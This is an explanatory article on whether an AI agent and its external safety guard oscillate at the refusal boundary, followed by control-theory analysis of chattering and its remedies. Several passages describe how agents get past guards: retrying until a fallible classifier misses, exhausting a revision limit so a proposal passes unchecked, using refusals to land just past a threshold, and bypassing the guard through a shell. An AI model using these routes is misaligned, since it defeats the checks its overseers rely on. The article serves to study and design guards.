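# Oscillation between a learned AI policy and an external guard at the refusal boundary

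## What is a guarded language agent, and what could oscillate at its refusal boundary?

A guarded language agent is a large language model that acts through software tools, paired with a separate program, the guard, that checks each action before it takes effect. The model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and some of that text consists of commands to delete a file, send a message, or deploy a release. The guard allows each command, blocks it, or replaces it. Developers could instead ask a person to approve every command, but people tire and stop reading what they approve, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

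If the model keeps proposing what the checker rejects, the two may settle down or go back and forth. Control engineers have developed remedies for a similar problem in machines called chattering, where a controller that switches sharply at a boundary can make the machine vibrate there. Whether anything like chattering happens in guarded language agents is an open question, and most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

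### A coding agent and its guard

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is one example. In its auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier reviews each tool call for signs of mass file deletion, data theft or malicious code. Calls that look safe proceed. When the classifier blocks a call, the model tries another approach, and if it keeps making calls that are blocked, the user eventually gets a permission prompt. This arrangement is now ordinary, since new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode since August 14, 2026, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced.

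The language model is the *policy*, the learned part that proposes the next token, answer or action. The classifier is the *guard*. In a typical formal version, from *DreamGuard* (2026), the guard receives the session history and the proposed action before each action runs, and returns pass, hold or block. Each time the guard blocks or changes a proposal counts as one *override*.

Many guards compute a number. Suppose a guard scores commands from 0 (harmless) to 1 (destructive) and intervenes at 0.5. Deleting a build folder that the agent created a minute ago might score 0.1, and wiping the production database might score 0.97. Deleting a folder called "old_data" that nobody has mentioned might score 0.48 or 0.53, depending on the rest of the conversation. The cutoff of 0.5 is the *threshold*, and the proposals that score exactly 0.5 form the *refusal boundary*.

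The distance from a proposal's score to the threshold is its *margin*. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measures it as an absolute value, |g(x) − τ|, where g(x) is the classifier's score and τ is the threshold. In that paper, harmless prompts that a model began to refuse after a safety intervention lay closer to the boundary than those it kept answering. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) keeps the sign, so a positive margin means the proposal is on the safe side. The sign is necessary if the margin is used as a safety reserve, because a proposal far on the forbidden side also has a large absolute margin.

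Some guards don't use a score. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) describes a guard that keeps a ledger of approvals and budgets. It refuses any deployment that lacks an unused approval, however the agent words the request. A guard of this kind has a boundary but no margin, because an approval is either available or not.

### A model's own refusal and a guard's block

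Language models also decline requests on their own because developers train them to. That refusal is part of the policy. The model samples it like any other text, and an attacker who can change what the model reads can change the refusal. Gu and Zhu similarly argue that a written rule such as "never deploy without approval" is only a request to the model, because it sits in the same context window that the attacker writes into.

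An external guard acts at a different place, between the action an agent proposes and the action the system admits for execution. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) separates these two actions. A blocked command does not run, whatever the model writes, unless the agent can bypass the guard. In one of Gu and Zhu's failure cases, the agent can do this by reaching the deployment service directly from a shell.

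Trained refusal has its own boundary. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) counted the boundary requests, on which a model's behaviour varied. It found 75 for GPT-5.2, between 32 and 38 for the Claude models, and only 18 for Llama 405B, which is strongly biased towards refusal. The boundary is steep, since at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 percent. The variation comes from random sampling, and no correction responds to it. By itself it is therefore noise and not chattering, which requires a correction that provokes the next move.

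### Three feedback loops

A system has a feedback loop when its output changes its next input. A guarded agent has at least three such loops, which run at very different speeds.

The *token loop* runs inside a single response. Its state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes this state as growing at every step by a token that either the model samples or a controller imposes. Ordinary decoding drives the state towards the boundary. It favours likely next tokens and, as *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) points out, gives no formal guarantee that the text stays in a safe region. Corrections to the model's internal activations drive the state back. In *BarrierSteer* (2026), a learned classifier marks out the safe set among those activations, and a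 control barrier function (a function that is positive inside the safe set and limits how fast the system may approach the edge) fixes the size of each correction. Nosrati and colleagues also describe LiSeCo, a related method that probes the activations at each layer and, only when the probe's score leaves an allowed band, makes the smallest change that brings it back. Such a correction can switch on and off many times in one paragraph. Oscillation here would presumably appear in the text as repeated turns towards and away from a forbidden subject.

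The *attempt loop* runs across a session. Its state consists of the conversation, including refusals, and whatever the agent has already changed in the world. Either the task or an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document the agent reads pushes the agent towards the boundary. The refusal, which reaches the model as an error message, pushes it back.

Gu and Zhu analyse this loop mathematically. Their example agent prepares a software release: it runs tests and a security scan, obtains approval, and deploys. Suppose that after the tests, but before the scan, the agent asks to deploy with probability h and otherwise asks for the scan. The guard refuses each premature request, but the refusal changes nothing, so the agent chooses again with the same probabilities. The expected number of refusals at this point is h/(1 − h), which is 9 at h = 0.9 and 49 at h = 0.98. A guard that refuses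 as little as possible at each step can refuse far more in total than a stricter one. If a stricter guard refuses to run the tests until the scan is done, the agent never reaches this point, and at h = 0.98 the average number of extra refusals over a whole run falls from about 24 (about half of 49, because only half the runs do the tests first) to just over 1.

This calculation assumes a simplified agent that does not remember being refused. Such an agent repeats itself at random, and it cannot oscillate in any interesting sense because that requires the refusal to change the next proposal. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real agent may adapt, repeat the refused call every time, or give up. Which of these it does matters more for oscillation than anything in the guard.

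The *training loop* is the slowest. Its state is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Reward for completed tasks or well-liked answers can push the policy towards the boundary, and a penalty for flagged outputs pushes it away. Nosrati and colleagues treat reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training models on people's preferences, as a control loop in which the model is the system, the feedback is the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) instead treats training as an open-loop problem, in which the weights are an input designed in advance, without feedback. The guard may also learn, in which case the boundary moves while the policy is moving too. *Organizational Control Layer* describes a bank of rules that grows out of verified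 failures, with each candidate rule passing paired tests before it enters a later version.

### Unstable, jerky, exploitable

Three kinds of trouble are worth looking for in each loop.

A guarded agent is *unstable* if the same proposal, or nearly the same one, passes at one moment and fails at the next. Shraga and colleagues measured something close to this in five simulated systems that reconfigure themselves, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. They held each proposed action fixed and had a deterministic checker judge it again eight simulator steps later. The verdict changed in 5.3 percent of cases in the job dispatcher and 48.4 percent in the sensor network, with no attacker involved. Eight steps is a plausible delay, since a guard that takes two seconds to answer is eight steps behind in a system that acts every quarter of a second. In the sensor network, the rate was already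 near 48 percent after a single step, which is consistent with a system that constantly crosses its threshold. Because the verdicts were recomputed afterwards on recorded trajectories, the results show that verdicts go stale, but not whether acting on a stale verdict causes the next crossing.

It is *jerky* if the corrections are large and abrupt. Here the decisions may be consistent, and the damage comes from the interruption. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested a monitor that rolled an agent back whenever its predicted risk of failure passed a threshold. On a set of multi-step questions, the agent succeeded 57 percent of the time without the monitor and 43 to 54 percent of the time with it, across thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9. Moving the threshold changed how often the agent was interrupted but not how much harm each interruption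 did. The monitor predicted failed tasks, not unsafe acts, but a safety guard that interrupts in the same way could well do the same harm. Engineers who let a language model steer physical quantities already take precautions. For example, the design in *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026) smooths the model's fluctuating outputs before they affect how a transmitter divides its power.

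It is *exploitable* if repetition or precise placement gets unsafe output past the guard. Repetition can work by chance. Gu and Zhu simulate a classifier that has an independent 10 percent chance of missing each injected command. Under that assumption, an agent with unlimited retries has a better-than-even chance of success by its seventh attempt (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). A guard that always gives the same verdict on the same text would resist repetition, so the agent would have to vary its wording.

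Repetition can also get a proposal past a guard by design. The decision gate in *Think Before You Act* (2026) discards a flagged proposal and prompts the model for another, up to a limit of two revisions for commands that write data. After that limit, the next proposal goes through without a check. This rule keeps the gate from blocking an agent forever, but it also lets an agent get past the gate by persistence alone.

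Precise placement means landing just on the passing side of the threshold. Each refusal helps the agent do this by revealing which side a proposal fell on, which is partly why Gu and Zhu hide the set of permitted actions from it. An oscillating policy keeps pushing against the guard and so stays close to the threshold, where a small scoring error can let through a proposal that should be refused. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* addresses this by requiring text to stay a fixed distance from the boundary, whereas earlier filters required only that it stay on the right side.

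### Why control theory, and how far anyone has taken it

Control theory studies systems in which one component acts and another corrects it, repeatedly and with a delay. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that agent safety is a problem of this kind, because harm comes more from a sequence of actions and their consequences than from any single output. They model the guard as a *safety filter* with a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for switching between policies. The filter runs the agent's own action while the monitor's value is above zero and switches to the fallback otherwise. In their simulated driving tests, the agent's success rate was no higher with a guard that could only stop the car than with no guard.

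That switching rule suggests an analogy with chattering in *sliding-mode control*, which drives a system onto a chosen surface and holds it there by switching the control at each crossing. Ortega, Fang and Romero (2025), in *Some Reflections on Sliding Mode Designs in Control Systems*, consider chattering apparently unavoidable in the method. *The Bode Plots for Sliding-Mode Control Design* (2025) traces it to very high gain (a very large response to a tiny error) in systems with small dynamics that the designer's model omits. A guarded agent has a similar layout. The task drives the policy towards the boundary from the permitted side, the guard pushes it back from the other side, and the guard's verdict arrives late. The analogy is limited because a conversation has no obvious velocity, and a language agent, unlike a conventional machine, can read an explanation of why it was corrected.

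As of early December 2026, no published study appears to apply sliding-mode analysis to a guarded language agent. Work that mentions both subjects tends to use the language model to help design control systems. For example, in *LLMs-guided adaptive compensator* (2025), a sliding-mode controller runs a reference system and the model helps design compensators for other systems. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) surveys the stability of networked and physical control systems that include language models. *Safe Sliding Mode Control in Position for Double Integrator Systems* (2025) combines sliding mode with a safety constraint for simple mechanical systems.

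The closest work on guarded text is *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, which uses a barrier method. The method improved clearance in numerical experiments, but its bound on tolerable disturbances is derived from the model and has not been tested in practice. The closest work on remedies is *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), which proposes *hysteresis*, here a rule that an agent may reverse a decision only if the reversal improves its objective by a set amount. The justification comes from the theory of switched systems. If every regime of a system is stable, with a common margin, the whole system stays stable as long as the average time it spends in a regime before switching, its average *dwell time*, is long enough. For a particular kind of supervisor, the hysteresis rule is enough to ensure this. The proposal concerns autonomous agents that react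 to their own signals and can amplify one another, and it does not include a guard.

Even experiments that run a guard in a live loop mostly don't count how often the guard starts and stops intervening, so they can't show whether it oscillates. When Pandya and colleagues let their guard correct a simulated driver, it intervened in 62.1 percent of time steps, and in 72.4 percent with a driver who heeded only urgent-sounding advice. Either figure could result from one long takeover or hundreds of rapid switches.

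## Why does a switching controller chatter, and what does each remedy cost?

Sliding-mode control switches rapidly on purpose. Engineers use it when they can't model a machine well, for example a motor whose load keeps changing. They choose a condition that the machine should satisfy, and the controller pushes the machine towards it harder than anything else can push it away, without computing the right correction at each moment. This would work perfectly with an infinitely fast switch, but real switches are slower, which causes chattering.

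Levant (2021), in *SISO Sliding Mode Control 2019*, dates the first such controllers to the 1930s. Stanislav Emelyanov introduced the broader family, variable-structure control, only in the 1960s, according to Ortega and colleagues. *The people behind feedback and machines* (2026) records that he and Vadim Utkin developed the theory of sliding modes and shared the 1972 Lenin Prize for it, and that engineers now use it widely in electric drives and power converters. The theory relies on the mathematician Aleksei Filippov's method for treating equations that jump, because the controller's push has no single value at the crossing point.

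### Reaching the surface, then sliding along it

Levant's introductory example is an object whose acceleration is a + bu, where u is the controller's push. The designer knows only that a lies between −1 and 1 and b between 1 and 2, and that both may change at any time. The controller should bring the object to position x = 0.

The designer first picks a line on which the object would behave well. If x is the object's position and v is its velocity, the line v + x = 0 works because the velocity on it is always −x. The object moves back at speed 1 from position 1 and at speed 0.5 from position 0.5, so it approaches zero without passing it. This line is called the *switching surface* because with more variables it is a surface. The quantity σ = v + x, which measures how far the object is from the line, is the *sliding variable*.

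The controller then has to bring the object onto the line. It pushes with strength 2 + |v| in the direction opposite to the sign of σ. Since b is at least 1, this push exceeds the combined effect of the worst possible a and the velocity by at least 1. The distance from the line therefore shrinks at a speed of at least 1 and reaches zero in finite time. Lecture notes from the University of Siena, *Sliding mode*, call this the reaching phase and the motion along the line the sliding phase.

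During ideal sliding, the push flips direction endlessly, and only its average affects the motion. Engineers call this average the *equivalent control*, and it equals the steady push that would hold σ at exactly zero. The switching produces it automatically, so nobody has to calculate it, which would require knowing a and b.

### What a delay does

A guard can be the simplest kind of switching controller, an on-off controller that engineers call a relay. Let the number x measure how close a system is to trouble, with the boundary at 0 and the forbidden side above it. Something pushes x up at a steady rate p = 0.5. Whenever x is above 0, the guard pushes it down at rate K = 2, so x falls at a net rate of K − p = 1.5. Otherwise the guard does nothing. Here x is the sliding variable, and ideal sliding means that x stays at 0.

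If the guard reacts instantly, x rises to 0 and stops. Its speed is +0.5 just below the boundary and −1.5 just above it, and Filippov's rule assigns it a weighted average of the two on the boundary. x stays still only if the weights are three quarters on +0.5 and one quarter on −1.5. So the guard is on a quarter of the time, which is p/K, and its average push is 0.5, which cancels the drift. A simulation in *The Bode Plots for Sliding-Mode Control Design* showed the same effect. A relay of strength 5 opposed a constant disturbance of 1, and its output, averaged over the vibration, was 0.9994.

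Now let the guard act on information that is T = 0.1 time units old. One cycle runs as follows:

1. x crosses 0 on its way up. The guard doesn't react for 0.1, so x climbs to pT = 0.05.
2. The guard switches on. x falls at 1.5 and is back at 0 after another 0.033.
3. The guard keeps pushing for 0.1 more, because its information is old. x falls to −(K − p)T = −0.15.
4. The guard switches off. x climbs at 0.5 and needs 0.3 to return to 0.

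The cycle takes 0.533 time units, or K²T/(p(K − p)) in general, and the guard is on for 0.133 of them, which is still 25 percent. The delay turns a standstill at the boundary into a repeated swing between 0.05 and −0.15, but the drift requires the same amount of guarding.

The overshoot, pT, does not depend on K, so a stronger guard does not enforce the boundary any better. With K doubled to 4, x still reaches 0.05, and the guard then pushes it back to −0.35. A faster guard, a slower drift or an earlier threshold does help.

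Infrequent checks and slow actuators can cause chatter too, even without a delay. Suppose the guard reacts at once but checks x only every 0.1 time units and holds its decision in between. Starting at 0.02, x goes to −0.13, −0.08, −0.03 and back to 0.02, and repeats this cycle forever. A slow actuator (the part that turns a command into a physical push) has a similar effect. In the same Bode-plot simulations, without any disturbance, an actuator with a time constant of 0.05 made the error swing by 0.166 to either side. The prediction was 0.159, which is 2/π times the relay's strength times the time constant. The total swing in the worked example is KT, so in both cases the swing is proportional to strength times lag.

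Lag also affects the period of the oscillation. *Self-sustained oscillations in discrete-time relay feedback systems* (2025) studies two-sided relays, which push in either direction, acting on a class of stable systems that move in steps. If the delay is P steps, any simple oscillation at least that long has a period between 2P and 4P + 2 steps, and one system can have several possible periods. If the system responds within the same step, such oscillations cannot occur. An engineer can therefore compare a vibration's period with the loop's delay, and a match is evidence that the feedback causes the vibration. With the one-sided guard above, the period is 4T when the drift is exactly half the guard's strength, and longer otherwise.

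### Levant's three classes of chattering

Every real system vibrates a little, so a useful definition of chattering has to separate harmless vibration from the kind that wears out a gearbox. *Chattering Analysis* (Levant, 2010) proposes one based on the energy the system would lose as heat if friction resisted every departure from the ideal smooth motion. For a single number such as x, held at a fixed point, the simplest version of this measure is the total distance x travels up and down.

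Levant then lets all the imperfections (delays, measurement errors and so on) shrink towards zero and classifies the chattering by what happens to the heat. If the heat also shrinks to zero, the chattering is *infinitesimal*, which is harmless and present in every control system. If the heat stays finite but doesn't vanish, the chattering is *bounded*. If it grows without limit, the chattering is *unbounded*. Levant treats the last two kinds as potentially destructive.

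The chattering in the worked example is bounded. In each cycle x travels 0.2 down and 0.2 up, which comes to 0.75 per time unit. Halving the guard's delay halves the swing but doubles the number of cycles per time unit, so x still travels 0.75 per time unit. In general, x travels 2p(K − p)/K per time unit, which doesn't depend on the delay T. Faster hardware therefore makes the vibration smaller and more frequent, but doesn't reduce wear by Levant's measure.

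Levant proved which class several common designs fall into:

| Design | Chattering |
|---|---|
| Hard switch (ordinary sliding mode) | Bounded |
| Continuous correction with a fixed slope | Infinitesimal |
| Continuous correction made ever steeper, with noisy measurements | Unbounded |
| The same steep correction with a cap on its strength | Bounded |
| Switching applied to the correction's rate of change | Infinitesimal |

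Chattering can be unbounded even when the correction is smooth, because a steep slope multiplies every measurement error and, without a cap, nothing limits the result. Levant concludes that a plain switch can be preferable to a very steep smooth controller if the switch is not too strong. In his pendulum simulation, a capped steep controller and a relay performed almost identically.

These classes are defined by the worst possible noise, so a design in the unbounded class may chatter little when the noise is milder. They also describe behavior as imperfections shrink to zero, but a real guard's delay stays above zero, and a smooth correction in the infinitesimal class can still oscillate at that delay.

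### Replacing the switch with a ramp

The most common remedy for chattering is a boundary layer, a band in which the correction grows gradually. Suppose the guard's push rises in proportion to x, from zero at x = 0 to full strength K at x = w, with w = 0.2.

With the ramp, the state settles where the guard's push equals the drift, so Kx/w = p and x = wp/K = 0.05. This point must lie past the boundary, because at the boundary the drift is still pushing and the guard isn't. The ramp leaves x at 0.05 permanently, whereas the hard switch lets it reach that value for an instant in every cycle. With the ramp, x also goes further past the boundary at first, climbing to 0.075 before it settles, because the early part of the push is weak as well as late.

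Whether it settles at all depends on the delay. If y is the distance from the resting point, then inside the ramp

y′(t) = −(K/w) · y(t − T),

where y′ is the rate of change of y. The correction responds to where the state was, not to where it is. If the correction is too steep, it is still pushing hard when the state has already returned, and each swing exceeds the last. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) gives the exact limit: the state settles only if KT/w is below π/2, about 1.57. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes what happens below that limit. Up to 1/e, about 0.37, a state that starts at rest away from its target returns without overshooting. Between 1/e and π/2 it swings back and forth with shrinking amplitude.

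In the worked example KT/w is 1.0, so x rings before settling. The ringing dies out only if the ramp is wider than 0.127. To prevent ringing altogether, the ramp must be at least 0.544 wide, and at that width x rests at 0.136, well past the boundary. These limits depend on the kind of lag. For a guard that reads x every 0.1 time units and holds its push constant between readings, the stability limit on KT/w is 2 instead of π/2, and at KT/w = 1 x reaches its resting point in one step.

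*Analysis of Chattering in Sliding Mode Control Systems* (Boiko, 2011) showed that a boundary layer eliminates chattering only if the slope inside the layer is low enough for the lags that the designer left out of the model. In Boiko's example, the critical slope was 99.99. At a slope of 121, the system vibrated persistently, and its smooth controller ran at full strength half of the time. At 493, it ran at full strength 90 percent of the time and was in practice a relay again. A low slope stops the vibration but makes the controller less accurate.

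Smoothing also removes the guarantee that the state reaches its target in finite time, because the correction fades as the state gets closer. *Robust Constrained Optimization via Sliding Mode Control* (2026) lists this as a drawback of smoothing. For a guard, the standing offset is usually the bigger problem. An offset of 0.05 is equally bad on either side of a machine tool's target, but a guarded system that stays at +0.05 is continuously breaking the rule.

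The ramp must therefore start on the safe side. If it starts at −0.05, x comes to rest exactly on the boundary, and if it starts at −0.075, the first overshoot stays inside as well. These figures depend on the drift, which the designer rarely knows. Starting the ramp at −w is more cautious, because the guard is then already at full strength when x reaches 0. Under any steady drift weaker than K, x then comes to rest inside the boundary, although a strong drift may carry it across briefly on the way. With the drift of 0.5, x rests at −0.15.

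The drawback is that the guard also interferes with safe states in a strip 0.2 wide. A hard switch needs a safety margin too, but a smaller one. Moving its threshold to −0.05 is enough to keep the peak of each cycle at the boundary, although the chattering continues.

### Why noise defeats the ramp

A ramp multiplies measurement error by its slope, K/w, which is 10 in the example, and adds the result to the push. An error of 0.01 changes the push by 0.1, which is a fifth of its average value and tolerable. Once the noise is wider than the layer, however, the ramp behaves like a switch. An error of 0.2 in either direction is as large as the layer and can move the reading from below the ramp to above it. The guard then jumps between no push and full push from one reading to the next, even though x has hardly moved.

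Chen and Chen (2008) write in *A New Design for Chattering Reduction in Sliding Mode Control* that the boundary layer has to be wide to reduce chattering but narrow to keep the control accurate. They simulated a layer 0.05 wide with measurement noise whose standard deviation was only 0.001. The state stayed close to zero, but the control signal chattered severely.

The noise in that simulation was fifty times smaller than the layer, which seems to contradict the rule. The likely explanation is that the sliding variable was a weighted sum of several measured quantities, so its error was much larger than the error in any one reading. A designer has to compare the layer with the noise in the sliding variable, rather than with the noise in the individual readings.

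Averaging the readings to reduce noise also adds delay, because the average includes old readings. If the guard in the worked example averaged its readings over the last 0.2 time units, its effective delay would double from 0.1 to 0.2. The longer delay would push the ramp past its stability limit and start an oscillation that the noise alone had not caused.

### Hysteresis, dwell time and a weaker switch

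Other remedies keep the switch and change when or how hard it acts. With hysteresis, the guard switches on when x rises to 0 but switches off only when x has fallen to a lower threshold, say −0.3. With a dwell time, it must stay on for a minimum period, say 0.5 time units, before it may switch off. A designer can also simply reduce K, as long as it remains above p. With the same drift and the same delay of 0.1, the worked example gives:

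| Guard | Highest x | Lowest x | Length of cycle | Time on | Travel per time unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard switch, K = 2 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.53 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Hysteresis, off at −0.3 | 0.05 | −0.45 | 1.33 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Minimum time on of 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.70 | 2.00 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Weaker switch, K = 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.72 | 83% | 0.17 |

Hysteresis and dwell time both make interventions rarer and longer. Neither reduces the total time the guard is on, because a guard that is either off or at full strength has to be on for a fraction p/K of the time to balance the drift. Neither reduces the travel, because the swing grows by the same factor by which the switching slows down. They are a good choice when the switching itself does harm, as it does in a relay whose contacts wear out, but a bad one when the harm comes from large swings.

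Hysteresis makes the guard less sensitive to noise. With thresholds 0.3 apart, a measurement error of 0.05 can slightly shift the moment of switching but can't make the guard flicker. The drawback is that hysteresis would make the guard in the example oscillate even if it had no delay. *Twenty Hopf-like bifurcations in piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2019) analyses how adding either hysteresis or delay to a switch turns a stable resting point into a repeating cycle.

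A *dead zone*, a band in which a two-sided relay doesn't push in either direction, sounds similar and also doesn't guarantee that oscillation stops. *Unimodal self-oscillations and their sign-symmetry for discrete-time relay feedback systems* (Tong, Grussler and Chong, 2026) extends the theory of delayed relays to this case and shows a system that keeps oscillating across its dead zone.

A dwell time is dangerous when it sets a minimum time *off*, because it prevents the guard from acting. During a wait of 0.5, the drift can carry x from the boundary to 0.25 beyond it, and a faster drift would carry it further. A minimum time *on* only leaves some of the safe region unused. A safety guard should therefore be free to switch on at any moment and be delayed only in switching off.

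The stability theorem usually used to justify dwell times in switched systems applies only when every regime is stable, so it does not cover this example. Neither of the example's regimes is stable, because x would rise forever in one and fall forever in the other. x stays near the boundary only because the guard keeps switching between them.

Of the remedies in the table, only the weaker switch reduces the travel. This agrees with Levant's conclusion that the chattering of a standard sliding mode shrinks only if its switching part does. However, a weaker switch leaves the guard with less strength in reserve. With K = 0.6, it can't hold against a drift of 0.7. It also recovers more slowly, taking 10 time units to bring the state back to the boundary from x = 1, while the stronger guard takes two thirds of a time unit.

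Choosing between a ramp and hysteresis can also change where the system goes. *A unified approach to explain contrary effects of hysteresis and smoothing* (Bonet, Seara and colleagues, 2016) discusses an example, originally from Filippov and Utkin, whose speeds towards the boundary happen to match those here, 0.5 from one side and 1.5 from the other. A second quantity moves along the boundary at −0.7 while the correction is off and at 1.3 while it is fully on.

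With hysteresis, the correction is fully on for a quarter of the time, so the second quantity drifts at 0.25 × 1.3 − 0.75 × 0.7 = −0.2. With smoothing, the correction stays at a quarter of its full strength, and the drift is +0.175 because the correction's side effect is not proportional to its strength. Both remedies hold the system at the same boundary but move it along that boundary in opposite directions. Bonet and colleagues prove that each result is the correct limit for its own kind of switch. When the side effect is not proportional to strength, a designer who wants only to stop a vibration may therefore also be choosing the direction of a slow drift.

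### Higher-order sliding modes

The most sophisticated remedy switches the push's rate of change instead of the push itself. The controller flips between "increase the push" and "decrease the push", and an integrator adds up these instructions into a continuously changing push, which is all the machine receives. Levant writes in his encyclopedia article that nothing in theory prevents designers from adding more integrators and "shifting the dangerous chattering deeper into a computer chip". According to him, the chattering shrinks because the controller holds both the sliding variable and its rates of change near zero. The continuity of the push, a common explanation, would not be enough by itself.

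The Bode-plot simulations test both designs against a constant disturbance of 1, with the same slow actuator. Under the relay, the error swung by 0.163 to either side of an average of 0.045. Under the integrated controller, it swung by 0.010 to either side of an average of practically zero. When the disturbance varied slowly, the integrated controller still vibrated less, but it followed the variation no better than the relay. The slow part of its error was 0.044, against the relay's 0.045.

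The integrated controller also needs the error's rate of change, which includes the unknown disturbance. Chen and Chen estimate this rate with an observer, an auxiliary model that runs alongside the real system and is continually corrected by measurements. With the observer, their controller removed the chattering under the same noise in which the boundary layer had failed. But small errors in a signal become large errors in its estimated rate of change. In a car-steering simulation, Levant's fourth-order controller was highly sensitive to sensor noise, and he suggests using extra sensors or a simpler controller in practice.

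The *super-twisting* algorithm is the best-known design that avoids measuring the rate of change. Its push has two parts:

u = −k₁ · √|x| · sign(x) + v, where v changes at the rate −k₂ · sign(x).

Here sign(x) is 1 above the boundary and −1 below it. The square-root term depends on the current distance from the boundary and shrinks to zero there. The term v accumulates over time, falling while x is above 0 and rising while x is below 0. In the worked example, with no delay, v would settle at −0.5, cancelling the drift, and x would rest exactly on the boundary. In the ideal case, super-twisting therefore combines the smooth push of a ramp with the accuracy of a switch.

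Super-twisting gives up protection against sudden changes. An ordinary relay can resist any disturbance weaker than K, however abruptly it arrives, but super-twisting relies on a limit on how fast the disturbance changes, because v needs time to follow. If the drift stopped suddenly, v would still be at −0.5 and would keep pushing x away from the boundary until v had unwound.

Super-twisting does not eliminate chattering in real equipment either. *Robust Constrained Optimization via Sliding Mode Control* rates its chattering as "None", but that rating leaves out actuator lag. Utkin had objected to super-twisting with examples in which it vibrated more than the plain relay it was supposed to improve on. Pérez Ventura and Fridman (2017) examined this objection in *Is It Reasonable to Substitute Discontinuous SMC by Continuous HOSMC?*, simulating both controllers against a sinusoidal disturbance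 of amplitude 1. With a slow wave (frequency 1) and a fast actuator (time constant 0.01), the error reached 0.011 under the relay and 0.0009 under super-twisting. With a fast wave (frequency 100) and a slow actuator (time constant 0.1), it reached 0.09 under the relay and 6.4 under super-twisting.

In their analysis, the relay's swing grows in proportion to the actuator's time constant, and super-twisting's grows with the square of the time constant, so super-twisting swings less than the relay when the time constant is small and more when it is large. With their settings, the two swings are equal when the time constant is one eighth of the disturbance's maximum size divided by its maximum rate of change. *Chattering analysis of Lipschitz continuous sliding-mode controllers* (2020) reports the same pattern.

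The calculation also agrees with Levant's classes. The power of the relay's vibration does not depend on the lag, whereas the power of super-twisting's vibration goes to zero as the lag does. Super-twisting therefore suits systems that are fast compared with whatever disturbs them, and the relay is better for a slow guard facing abrupt pushes.

### The conditions for chattering

In the guard example, chattering requires all four of the following:

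- **A persistent push.** Something keeps driving the state towards the boundary. With p = 0 the guard would push x back once, and x would stay there. In a two-sided controller, the correction from the other side can supply this push.
- **An abrupt correction.** The correction is a jump, or a slope too steep for the delay. In the example, a ramp with KT/w below π/2 lets the vibration die out.
- **A return to where the push resumes.** The correction leaves the state in a place where the same push acts on it again. If the guard moved x somewhere the drift didn't reach, or stayed on for good after its first intervention, there would be no second crossing.
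- **Delay, noise or discrete steps.** Any one of these is enough to make the correction arrive late, respond to an error, or last too long. Without them the state would slide smoothly along the boundary.

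## What happens when a controller keeps pushing against a safety filter?

Robots with safety filters still vibrate near the boundary, even though a safety filter seems like it should prevent chattering. The filter changes the policy's command only as much as safety requires, and the change grows gradually near the boundary, whereas the guard in the worked example pushes at full strength or not at all.

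The policies considered here have no information about their filters and don't learn from them. When the filter corrects a command, the policy issues the original command again. Chattering requires this persistent push against the filter.

### The smallest safe correction

Many filters use a control barrier function. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations…*, write the filter's task as an optimisation problem:

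choose u to minimise ‖u − π(x)‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ(h(x)).

Here π(x) is the policy's command, u is the command the filter sends on, h is the barrier function, and ḣ is its rate of change under u. The function γ is increasing and is zero at the edge. The system may approach the edge, but more and more slowly.

Suppose a policy commands the speed of a robot driving towards a wall, and the filter uses γ(h) = 2h, where h is the robot's distance from the wall in metres. The robot may then approach at up to 2 m/s from one metre away and up to 0.5 m/s from 25 cm away. If the policy always commands 1 m/s, the filter does nothing until the robot is 50 cm from the wall. It then slows the robot smoothly to a stop at the wall and holds it there by cancelling the whole command. The correction grows steadily from zero as the robot nears the wall, and it doesn't oscillate.

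The robot glides only if the filter updates often enough, as with any ramp. When the filter updates every 0.75 seconds, the robot goes through the wall, comes back, and crosses again, but the swings shrink. When the interval is longer than one second, the swings grow. A slower filter therefore needs a flatter γ, which makes it intervene further from the wall.

### When the filter runs in steps

Discrete steps cause a worse fault in a drone, which changes its speed through thrust instead of setting it directly like the robot in this example. Brunke and colleagues simulated a system with the barrier h = 1 − 1.31x₁² − 4x₂², where x₁ is position and x₂ is velocity. When the velocity is zero, a tiny change in velocity has almost no effect on h, so every thrust satisfies the condition. The filter passes the policy's command unchanged, and the drone follows it for a whole step. By the next step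 the drone is moving towards the edge. Thrust still has only a weak effect on h, so the filter has to make a very large correction, which can bring the velocity back through zero.

In this simulation, the policy always output −0.1. The filter updated a thousand times per second, yet its output swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set. In a test on a real miniature drone, the policy commanded a downward thrust of 5 percent of the drone's weight, and the filter was meant to keep the drone off the floor. The filtered thrust varied rapidly between 14 percent of the weight downward and 37 percent upward, and the drone also left the safe set.

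Brunke and colleagues tried three repairs:

- **A backup command.** The filter favours a known safe command wherever thrust has little effect on h. On the drone this reduced the vibration to about 2 percent of its weight and kept it inside the safe set.
- **A rotated safe set.** Turning the set by 30 degrees moves the troublesome states to places where the policy's own command is safe. This removed the chattering, but the designer must know where those states lie and check that the rotated set is still valid.
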